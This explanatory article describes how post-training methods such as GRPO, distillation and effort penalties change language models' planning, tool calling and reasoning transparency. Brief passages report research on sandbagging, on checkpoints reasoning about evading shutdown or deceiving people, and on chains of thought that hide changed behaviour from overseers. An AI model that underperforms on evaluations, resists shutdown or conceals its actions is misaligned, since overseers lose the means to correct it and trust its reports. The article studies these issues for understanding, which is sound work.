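# How post-training changes planning, tool use and reasoning transparency in language models

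## How post-training changes what a model tends to do

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This pretraining produces a base model. Post-training is everything they do to the network afterwards. They give it example responses to imitate, favour some of its outputs over others, and let it attempt tasks that a program can mark. This turns the base model into a chatbot, or into an agent that uses software tools to work through long tasks.

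Most published results of post-training are test scores, which do rise, but the training also changes how a model works. Planning style is how a model lays out, commits to and revises a plan, as distinct from how well it plans. Tool-use propensity is how readily it calls a search engine, code interpreter or other program when it could do without one. Transparency of reasoning is how well a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before acting or answering, lets a reader see what produced the result. Sandbagging is underperforming on an evaluation in a way that conceals the model's real ability. Developers shape some of these traits on purpose, for instance by adding examples of tool calls to the training data, while others change as a by-product of training for something else.

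### From predicting text to completing tasks

The post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models had learned the answer, George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gives that answer and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

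Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers pair prompts with good responses and continue next-token training, with the model now predicting only the response tokens. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model might add another question about Germany. Training on replies such as "The capital of France is Paris" teaches it to answer instead. The model imitates the length, layout and tone of the examples as well as their content.

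In preference training, human raters or another model compare two whole responses to the same prompt, and the model is trained to favour the preferred one. If raters prefer warm replies to blunt ones when a user panics about a presentation, the model becomes warmer with anxious users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to predict these judgements and scores new responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the compared pairs, without a second network.

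Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no demonstrations. A code patch gets a reward of 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails, regardless of how the model produced it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the method, summarizes this as "check the destination, skip the path". Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026) that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, the model that made the method famous, rewarded correct answers and proper format but did not score the reasoning text. The model still learned to backtrack and correct itself in that text.

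Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A small model that learns from a stronger model's worked solutions imitates both the answers and the way the teacher sets them out, so it can pick up habits from another developer's post-training. Distillation is often done through SFT. For example, models including OpenAI's GPT-4o generated most of Tülu 3's roughly one million SFT examples. In a newer variant, the student writes its own attempts and one or more teachers correct them. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train separate specialists and then use this method to combine their skills in one student, with nine teachers for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

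Post-training has shifted quickly toward reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million preference pairs but only some ten thousand prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the amount used for pretraining. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the compute used to train leading models, so its side effects matter more than they did when it was a small final step.

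### One number for a whole rollout

Those side effects are easiest to see in the arithmetic of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model writes a group of rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the reasoning, any tool calls and the answer. Each rollout earns a reward, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

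A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has eight rollouts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, because the standard deviation is smaller. On the hardest prompts, a single lucky success therefore makes the model much more likely to repeat everything in that rollout.

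The algorithm gives the same advantage, A, to every token in the rollout. *DRACO* (2026), a work on training agents for long tasks, explains that a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero does neither. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that, with a reward only at the end, the method can separate good rollouts from bad ones but cannot identify which tokens inside a rollout deserved the credit. So training changed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text even though that text was not scored on its own.

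Take the eight rollouts again, and suppose that both correct ones and two of the wrong ones begin by restating the question. The restating receives 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, a net push of about +2.3, even though the answers alone set the rewards. In general the net push on a habit is positive whenever rollouts that show it score above the group's average. The habit need not have helped. Chance pairings push in both directions and tend to cancel over thousands of groups; a habit that regularly accompanies success does not cancel, whether it causes the success or merely turns up in the same rollouts. (The full algorithm also caps the size of each update and can penalise drift from a reference model, which slows this process without changing its direction.)

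A reward for accuracy alone can strengthen traits that help a model answer correctly, and developers sometimes rely on this. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a model trained with a prompt that asks for a plan before the answer. Rewarding only accuracy then encourages useful plans, since better plans lead to more correct answers. Such a reward does not preserve traits that have no effect on accuracy. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that an answer-only reward allows the language of the chain of thought to move arbitrarily far from human language, whereas SFT keeps the movement within a fixed bound because the model must keep matching a fixed set of examples. The theorem establishes only how much drift is possible. The actual amount depends on the task, and in their experiments drift appeared when the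 model had to find behaviour that training could not simply elicit from the base model.

A reward may raise a model's score even when it isn't correlated with success. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, describes how researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with true rewards. One explanation is that the cap on updates amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is contamination. Given 60% of a problem's text, the model could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the benchmark, so it had probably seen the problems before. A third is that the gain came from the strength of the model, and that the bias from the cap is too small to matter. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with the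 same training. The cause is still disputed, but a higher score doesn't prove that the reward taught the model something.

Rewards can also favour a habit directly without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's frequent goblin metaphors to the training of a "Nerdy" personality option, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the Nerdy option accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The remaining third came from modes that never received the reward, because a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to them.

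SFT also has unintended effects. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. The model replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They argue that developers assemble post-training data in separate chunks, each for one purpose, and that a model learns accidental cues for when to apply each behaviour, such as the phrasing of a question. In Tülu 3, whose training data are public, they traced several failures to patterns in the SFT examples, and those patterns persisted through the later stages, including reinforcement learning. Their tool searches specifically for failures, so its hit rates do not measure how often ordinary users encounter them. However, the prompts it found still produced failures after rephrasing, at rates mostly in the tens of percent, so the failures were not just accidents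 of wording.

### Whether a model can, and whether it does

Capability is what a model can do. Propensity is how often it does something, over a stated range of tasks and settings, when it is free to do otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the two differently. For capability, it uses the standard model of testing, in which the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so more ability always raises the chance of success. For propensity, it multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity is within a band. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half and $500 with a probability of 1%. The middle option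 has the highest expected value, at $15, but a chooser who is too reckless or too timid misses it, even if they are good at arithmetic.

The researchers tested the idea on six families of models, which they pushed towards either end of traits such as risk aversion. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the fitting, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. The researchers also note that ordinary propensity tests often reduce a tendency to one average, such as "plans in 40% of cases", which means little without knowing which cases were tested. These tests also often ask a model what it would do instead of observing what it does, and confuse unwillingness with inability when the items are hard.

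A capability score does not measure how a model tends to behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which gives models simulated dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found that their tendency to misuse the tools was largely decoupled from their general capability. It is just as easy to mistake a change in habit for new ability. A model that knows an answer but rambles past it may fail a test, and if a little supervised fine-tuning corrects the habit, the improvement will look like new knowledge. In what Lambert calls the elicitation view, post-training draws out what the model learned in pretraining. He thinks this view fits light recipes much better than the heavy reinforcement learning behind current frontier models, so a change in behaviour after post-training may reflect new ability, a new habit or both.

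### Tracing a change to its cause

If one company's product plans at length and another's starts work at once, post-training is only one possible cause. The products have different base models and data, and they may also have different hidden system prompts (standing instructions the user does not see) and sampling settings (which control the randomness of the output). Raschka notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, each with about five or six levels of reasoning effort, so one model name covers more than a dozen configurations. Lambert considers small differences between companies' published scores meaningless for similar reasons. Scores on most of the Olmo 3 developers' evaluations had standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the set-up stayed the same, and changing the prompt can move a score further than that.

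The better method is to compare checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model at successive points in training. The tester holds constant the prompts, the sampling settings and the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions), so that only the weights differ. This requires developers to publish intermediate checkpoints, and few do. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released checkpoints and data from every stage of an open model family, described in *Olmo 3*. From one 7-billion-parameter base, they trained a "Think" version for long reasoning, an "Instruct" version for short direct replies, and "RL-Zero" versions that skipped SFT and went straight to reinforcement learning.

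In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the Think line to test whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to reason about evading shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. They gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 tasks and system prompt, sampled the responses without randomness, and had another model judge them.

| Checkpoint | Responses showing the tendency | 95% interval |
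|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Comparing only the SFT model with the final one would have shown a fall but missed the rise before it. The height of the peak is doubtful because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the labels at step 200, compared with 88% at the end. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response is also a concern because the model reasons at length, and some checkpoints may be cut off before reaching an answer more often than others. The evidence for a decline from the SFT model to the final one is stronger, at least for this model and benchmark.

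Comparisons that start from a base model need extra care. A base model has no trained chat format, so it may only continue a prompt that suits later checkpoints. It may also have already seen the kinds of data used in post-training. Olmo 3's developers, for example, included instructions and reasoning traces in "midtraining", a stage between the bulk of pretraining and SFT, to prepare the model for later training. A trait that seems to come from pretraining may therefore come from midtraining.

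Stage names also leave out the order of training and the data used. Among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models with their post-trained versions, OLMo 2 went through DPO before reinforcement learning and Apertus 1.5 went through it afterwards. The training objective and the data change together from one public checkpoint to the next, so *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) treats its comparisons between such checkpoints as observational. Separating their effects requires models trained for that purpose. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained 297 checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B with different stages, orders and mixtures of data, and measured which political party each one favoured. On a scale from 0 (Republican) to 1 (Democratic), the first SFT stage alone left the model at 0.00, 0.51 or 0.98, depending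 on the mixture. Because the method was the same each time, a finding that SFT changed a trait is incomplete without a description of the training examples.

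## Planning style: how a model lays out and revises its work

Given the same bug report, one coding agent may list its steps before opening a file, while another starts editing and corrects itself as it goes. The two may fix the bug equally often, but they differ in planning style, which a tester can measure from rollouts along five dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Written or implicit | Share of rollouts with a plan in the text before the first action |
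| Look-ahead | Number of future steps the text works through before the model acts |
| Commitment | Point at which the model settles on an approach, and how often it later changes course |
| Checking and backtracking | Number of times it tests a result or returns to an earlier step |
| Effort | Tokens, turns and tool calls per task |

Look-ahead in this sense is separate from a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

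In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared responses from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, before and after reinforcement learning. The problems came from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Across 16 responses to the same problem, the base model used an average of 15.6 different openings, while the trained model used 3.2. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 before training, and its responses were twice as long. These counts are proxies for planning and revision. "Wait" may introduce a real check or just more of the same reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which suppressing such words shortened responses without lowering accuracy.

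Planning ability can stay the same while style varies. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, trained models from scratch in an artificial crafting world and varied the templates for setting out plans in the training examples. Models that learned one good template succeeded about as often as models that learned four. Length is also a poor measure of style. Reinforcement learning there moved the length of the reasoning towards that of whichever template earned more reward, so it could make the text longer or shorter.

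A harder case for the definition is a model that writes a plan and then does not follow it. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will read the tests, locate the fault and edit one file, and then edits three files without reading anything. A tester who only counts written plans would call it a careful planner. On the commitment dimension it scores close to zero, which is why the definition has to cover what happens after the plan. If the agent had read the tests and found that the plan was pointless, dropping it would count as revision. If it would have made the same three edits after any plan, or none, its real planning was implicit and the text was a preamble. A tester can tell the two apart by swapping in a different plan, holding everything else constant, and checking whether the actions change. (Whether written reasoning reflects what determined the output is the question of faithfulness,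 which has its own section.)

### What pretraining supplies and post-training shapes

Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so it is hard to know whether a planning habit existed before post-training. Men and colleagues avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. In their world, an agent receives some items and a target, and must combine items in the right order using recipes it learned in training. Short tasks take one to five steps, medium ones six to eight, and long ones nine or more.

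Some models learned to write out the goal, the recipe and the missing ingredients before acting, while others learned to name the next action directly. The direct models learned faster at first, but the ones that wrote out their reasoning ended 9.4 points higher on short tasks and 45.8 points higher on long ones. The length of the training examples also mattered. A model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of short test tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but under 1% of medium-length tasks and no long ones. Adding 5% of the available medium-length examples to its training raised its success on medium-length tasks to 52%.

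The researchers then mixed poor planning patterns into the pretraining data and tested whether post-training could remove them. They compared GRPO, which rewarded only the final outcome, with distillation on the student's own attempts. The table shows average success over short, middle and long tests after post-training on long tasks.

| Patterns in pretraining data | Before | After GRPO | After distillation |
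|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good | 79.3% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| 4 good, 4 poor | 26.1% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| 4 good, 8 poor | 15.2% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

When the data contained only good patterns, there were no worse ones to select against. With an even mixture, both methods made the better patterns more common, and the improvement carried over to farming and electronics tasks even though post-training used only alchemy tasks. With mostly poor patterns, GRPO failed on long tasks. Nearly every rollout fails in this case, so most groups provide no learning signal, and a rare success reinforces its bad steps along with its good ones.

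Distillation avoids this because the teacher scores every token, but it needs a good teacher and narrows the student's behaviour. With the even mixture, the model trained with GRPO solved 54.7% of tasks in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 46.4% for the distilled model. Distillation was also bad at replacing facts. In one example, the student had learned to make wool from a lamb and the teacher had learned to make it from cotton seed. Training on a teacher with different recipes damaged the student's existing recipes without fully establishing the new ones. Men and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning suits general planning patterns, while task-specific knowledge is better taught through supervised fine-tuning.

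The experiment does not isolate the effect of planning style. The good patterns combined explicit planning with optimal decisions, and the poor ones combined direct answers with bad decisions, so we cannot attribute the collapse in the last two rows to the missing plans alone.

### Rewarding the plan itself

A reward for the final answer affects a plan only indirectly. In *Plan Then Action*, Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored the plan as well. They began with supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions. Another language model had condensed each solution into a short outline without calculations, and the model being trained learned to write the outline first, then the reasoning and the answer.

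In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes several plans for each question and then several complete solutions under each plan. A plan's score is the share of its solutions that reach the right answer. A softmax function turns these scores into plan rewards that add up to 1, with more going to the better plans. Each solution then earns:

total reward = answer reward (1 or 0) + β × plan reward + format reward

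Suppose two plans have four solutions each, and three solutions succeed under plan A but only one under plan B. The plans score 0.75 and 0.25, which a softmax with a temperature of 0.5 turns into rewards of 0.73 and 0.27. Weighted by β = 0.5, the best setting in the experiments, these rewards add 0.37 and 0.13. Not counting format, a correct answer therefore receives a total reward of 1.37 under plan A and 1.13 under plan B. The solutions used to score the plans also serve as the rollouts for the update, so the method needs no more samples than ordinary GRPO.

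The reward is useful for training a model that ignores its own plans, because only plans that change the outcome earn a consistent advantage. If plans make no difference to what follows, they all succeed about equally often, and any difference in reward is due to chance. However, the reward does not check whether the reasoning carries out the plan's steps, so a plan might help merely by mentioning the right theorem.

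On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 34.2% before training, 54.8% after GRPO and 58.5% with the plan reward. The same method without the plan reward averaged 54.6%, so the extra gain seems to come from the reward and not from the layout. The advantage over GRPO was smaller for stronger models, at 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.9 for Qwen3-14B. Dou and colleagues also found that asking the untrained 7B model to plan could lower its accuracy because its plans were bad, while plans from a stronger model helped.

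### Low, medium and high effort

Effort is the dimension that developers control most openly. DeepSeek's model card for V4 lists three modes, called Non-think, Think High and Think Max. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains how the company trained a later model to follow a numerical setting. A line in the system prompt gives an effort level b from 1 to 100. During reinforcement learning the model answers each question at several levels, and every response loses some reward for its length:

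length penalty = min(C, k(b) × reasoning tokens / reference length), where k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

C caps the penalty, k₀ sets its overall strength and b_min is the lowest effort level used in training. The penalty per token falls as the requested effort rises. If τ were 25, for example, the penalty per token at level 100 would be about a seventh of that at level 50. The algorithm compares responses only with others at the same level, because otherwise short low-effort answers would be compared with long ones that had a better chance of being right. The model thus learns several behaviours with one set of weights, and the number in the prompt selects among them. Levels between the trained ones produce intermediate behaviour. The public service's "low" setting is level 50, the middle of the scale, and its "high" and "max" settings are levels 75 and 100.

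The penalty has to be large enough for the setting to work. *e1* (2025) trained models to follow an effort parameter and found that changing it affected neither length nor accuracy when the penalty was small. The parameter took effect with a penalty ten times larger. Across the datasets tested, requesting more effort generally led to more tokens and higher accuracy.

Developers can also train a model to adjust its effort to each problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the length penalty on correct answers by sᵞ, where s is the share of rollouts that solved the problem and γ is a constant. With γ = 1, the penalty is weighted seven times as heavily when seven of eight rollouts solve the problem as when only one does. The model learns to spend less time on easy problems than on hard ones.

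Effort labels differ between products and may control more than how many tokens a model uses. According to Raschka, the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6 uses about as much effort as Max but divides the work among four subagents. A measurement of planning style therefore applies only to the effort setting used in the test, since a model that rarely checks its work on "low" may check it constantly on "max".

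### Copying the actions without the reasoning

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tested in *CoT-Proxy* whether a student model could learn from a teacher's actions alone. If a model's written reasoning fully determined its behaviour, teaching it new behaviour should require teaching it new reasoning. The student, Qwen3-4B, already wrote long chains of thought, and the teacher was the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The main setting was AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks by operating apps through code.

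The researchers recorded 270 rollouts by the teacher and prepared them in different ways to train the student. One version kept the teacher's reasoning. A second left the reasoning block empty and trained the student only on the action that followed. A third also left the block empty but added a short summary of the teacher's reasoning, a "CoT-proxy", between the block and the action. To preserve the student's other abilities, the training also penalised drift on its own earlier responses to unrelated prompts. At test time every student could reason freely before acting.

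| Training material | Tasks solved | Median reasoning per turn | Early reasoning containing "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial student) | 7.3% | 541 tokens | 98% |
| Teacher's reasoning and actions | 29.2% | 70 tokens | 5% |
| Actions only | 17.9% | 219 tokens | 90% |
| Actions and summaries | 34.5% | 49 tokens | 77% |

The student trained only on actions solved more than twice as many tasks as before, but its reasoning still sounded the same. It opened every early reasoning block with "Okay", as the initial student had. The student trained on the teacher's reasoning opened 85% of its early blocks with "The user wants", as the teacher usually did. Training on actions alone also improved the larger Qwen3-32B, from 11.5% to 25.4%.

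A familiar written style is thus weak evidence that a model's behaviour has stayed the same. An overseer who knew the initial student's reasoning would recognise the trained model's phrasing and could miss that its actions had changed. The median reasoning block, however, shrank by more than half, although the long deliberation at the start of each task remained (4,739 tokens before training and 4,601 after).

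A writing habit can depend heavily on context. The third student was trained to write a summary before every action but never wrote one at test time. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write summaries only after an empty reasoning block, and the block was no longer empty once the student could think. The summaries also did not have to come from the teacher's real reasoning. When the researchers had a model invent an explanation for each action after the fact, the student still reached 29.0%. Text that explains a decision can therefore teach a student to make similar decisions even if it played no part in the original one.

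The student's reasoning may still have influenced its actions. The student wrote it before acting, and Kopiczko and colleagues believe that it carries out the new policy. Testing this would require changing the reasoning and checking whether the next action changes. Saying that the student "acts like the teacher" also overstates the similarity, since the student solves 18% of tasks and the teacher solves 61%.

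### Does reinforcement learning create strategies or select them?

Men and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way of selecting patterns learned in pretraining. Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether it does more than that, and much of the argument depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so a large k reveals strategies that a model has but rarely uses.

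Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises success when a model gets few attempts at each problem, but that base models catch up when given many. On this view, the training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. In replies the same year, ProRL reported that prolonged training enabled a model to solve some problems that its base model had failed despite extensive sampling, and Yuan and colleagues found similar effects on tasks that require combining known skills.

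Several experiments from 2026 support the view that post-training selects among abilities the base model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, another 2,000 steps of training produced what the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

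In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model was shown before reinforcement learning. The problems used arithmetic modulo 11 with relabelled digits. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest by working forwards, and in others it had to find the unknown starting number, which is easiest by working backwards. Reinforcement learning on harder problems levelled off at about 60% accuracy after fine-tuning on forward solutions only, and at about 50% after fine-tuning on backward solutions only. A model fine-tuned on both reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which approach to use for which problem. No new approach appeared in any run.

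Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised their model's accuracy on AIME from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find which token choices accounted for the gain, they let the base model write each response but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model did, was enough to recover 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions.

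This is close to selection, since the base model wrote 96% of the text, but training did more than make the base model's most likely answers even more likely. If that were its only effect, a sampling method that favours those answers more strongly should have a similar effect, but it gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The few borrowed tokens also changed the direction of everything after them and nearly doubled the length of the responses.

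The best evidence that post-training can create new strategies comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, so they knew everything it had seen. Then they rewarded it for reducing a string to a target symbol within 256 tokens, and made many of the strings too long to reduce one rule at a time. The model began to combine rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could rewrite "bae" as "a" in a single step. These combined steps started to spread after about 5,000 iterations and became more common than single-rule steps by about 12,500. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained one solved them reliably within 16 attempts. Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model,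 showed a similar effect when it learned to simplify logic circuits.

Comparing successful attempts with failed ones removed most of the invalid shortcuts, because GRPO also penalises steps that are common in failures. Another model, trained only to imitate its own successful attempts, also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid because it copied every step of a success, including the faulty ones.

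These findings are compatible. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task, familiar strategies were enough for near-perfect accuracy, while Abdulsalam and colleagues made the familiar route too long to succeed. Reinforcement learning may build new combinations mainly when the old methods stop working and training continues for long enough. Even then, the model used rules it already knew, and no experiment here produced a strategy without drawing on such prior knowledge. Whether a reliable new combination counts as a new strategy depends partly on how the term is defined.

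On long tasks, pass@k cannot settle whether training only selects among strategies the base model already has. These tasks require so many correct choices in a row that even hundreds of samples may miss a strategy the model has. Men and colleagues found base models that scored near zero but improved greatly after training, although the pretraining data already contained successful solutions. All these experiments also used models of at most eight billion parameters and far less reinforcement learning than leading models receive. If training only selects, developers can sample a base model heavily to see in advance which planning styles training might favour. Combined steps are harder to predict, and they leave less of the working written out.

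### Committing too early

A model may settle on a strategy too soon, however it acquired that strategy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning makes this likely. They treat a reasoning agent as one that scores each available action by how good it looks now and takes the highest-scoring one. Suppose action A scores 0.9 and leads to a dead end, while action B scores 0.6 and leads to a large reward two steps later. The agent takes A and gets nothing. The loss can be arbitrarily large, because the reward behind B can be. Beam search keeps several partial paths open, but it does not remove the problem, because enough attractive dead ends can push out the right path at the first step. Looking one step ahead and comparing outcomes can be enough to avoid such a trap.

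The researchers tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on questions that required following a chain of links through a database. The agent had a map that was certain to contain a correct path. Choosing one step at a time worked much worse as the chains grew longer. Beam search helped a little, and simulating a few steps ahead helped more. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the forced step was wrong but tempting. The researchers' own planner, FLARE, simulates several futures, commits only to the next action and then plans again. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE often beat GPT-4o with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

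The proofs assume that reasoning relies only on scores that contain no information about the future. They show that such an agent can fail badly in some environment, but not how often real models do. Reinforcement learning with a reward at the end makes early actions more likely when they lead to later success, so a trained model's first preference can already reflect distant consequences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but object that such planning happens during training and cannot revise a bad commitment during the task. Yet a model can explore alternatives in its chain of thought before it acts, as the models in the crafting world did when they worked backwards from the target to the ingredients. Look-ahead like FLARE's also needs a way to predict what each action will do. The database supplied one, but an agent that sends an email or changes a live system usually has to guess.

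## Tool-use propensity: when a model calls a tool and when it does not

When an agent cannot predict what an action will do, it can often run a search or a few lines of code to find out before acting. A tool call is text in an agreed format. The scaffold detects this text, runs the requested program and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then continues. Post-training teaches the model the format and changes how often it calls tools.

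### Measuring the habit

Three quantities describe tool-use propensity. The initiation rate is the share of rollouts that contain at least one call. Depth is the average number of calls in those rollouts. Calibration is how reliably the model calls a tool when a call helps and refrains when it does not. The average number of calls per question combines initiation rate and depth, so it is the same for a model that makes one call on every question and a model that makes ten calls on every tenth question and none on the rest.

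Calibration is the hardest to measure, because it depends on what the model would have done without the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, ran each checkpoint twice on the same questions, once with a tool and once without. The difference in accuracy splits exactly into four parts:

effect of tool access = call gain + no-call gain − call harm − no-call harm

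Call gain comes from questions the model fails alone but solves after calling the tool, and call harm comes from questions it solves alone but gets wrong after a call. The no-call terms cover questions where the result changes even though the model never uses the tool, perhaps because the tool description in the prompt distracts it. Each term is a product of three factors. If a model fails 40% of questions alone, calls the tool on half of those and solves a quarter of the questions on which it called, the call gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5 percentage points. A small call gain can therefore mean that the model had few failures to correct, called the tool too rarely or used it badly.

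A model can make four kinds of mistake with tools. Running Python to add two small numbers is a needless call. Using a weather service to answer a history question is an irrelevant call. Answering a question about this morning's news from memory is a missed call. The fourth is trusting a bad result, as when a search returns the name of a former chancellor and the model reports him as the current one. These mistakes need separate tests because reducing one can increase another. A model that learns to call tools less often will make fewer needless calls, but it may also miss more useful ones.

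*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 16 models called a Python interpreter on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Each model first answered every question eight times without tools, and a question counted as easy for that model if it was right at least four times. The models averaged 0.93 calls per easy question, only slightly fewer than on hard ones. On a separate benchmark that offered only unsuitable tools, leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open models 37.5% of the time.

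Models also fail to call tools when they need them. Qwen3-8B often made no call on questions it almost never solved without tools, yet it averaged 2.2 calls on questions it solved without them more than 90% of the time.

Access to the interpreter lowered accuracy on easy questions by an average of 6.8 points for leading models, 14.5 for ordinary open models and 3.3 for models trained with RLVR to use tools. Part of this drop occurred because the model had been lucky in the eight attempts used to class some questions as easy, and that luck did not carry over to the next test. Bad calls cannot easily explain all of the rest. GLM-4.6 lost five points while making only 0.09 calls per easy question, so more than half of its calls would have had to ruin a correct answer to account for that loss. The tool's description may itself lower accuracy. When Ma and colleagues showed two vision models a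 description of a tool but blocked its use, accuracy fell by 5.8 and 13.0 points.

### What an answer-only reward does to tool calls

Under GRPO, a reward for correct answers can increase needless tool calls. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, four times with a tool and four times without. Three of the tool rollouts succeed, but only one of the tool-free rollouts does. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. The advantages sum to 3 − 1 = +2 for the tool rollouts and 1 − 3 = −2 for the tool-free ones, so the update makes tool calls more likely, and this may extend to questions the model could answer without a tool.

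On an easy question, all eight rollouts succeed and the four needless tool calls carry no penalty, so every advantage is zero and training does not discourage those calls. If the model cannot distinguish easy questions from hard ones, the tendency to call the tool that it learns on hard questions will spread to easy ones.

The same arithmetic gives a general rule:

net push towards calling = N × I × (1 − I) × (C − D) / s

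N is the number of rollouts, I the share that call a tool, C the success rate of rollouts with calls, D the success rate of those without, and s the standard deviation of the rewards. On the hard question, the push is 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 2. Its direction depends only on whether rollouts with calls currently succeed more often than those without. If a single tool rollout on the easy question crashes and the other seven rollouts succeed, the push becomes −1.5. When nearly every rollout calls a tool, the push shrinks towards zero because there are few rollouts without calls to compare against.

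Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved a matching result in *PRIOR* for an idealised form of training, in which the initiation rate changes at speed I(1 − I)(C − D). They treat each question separately, so the proof does not cover how a habit spreads from one question to another.

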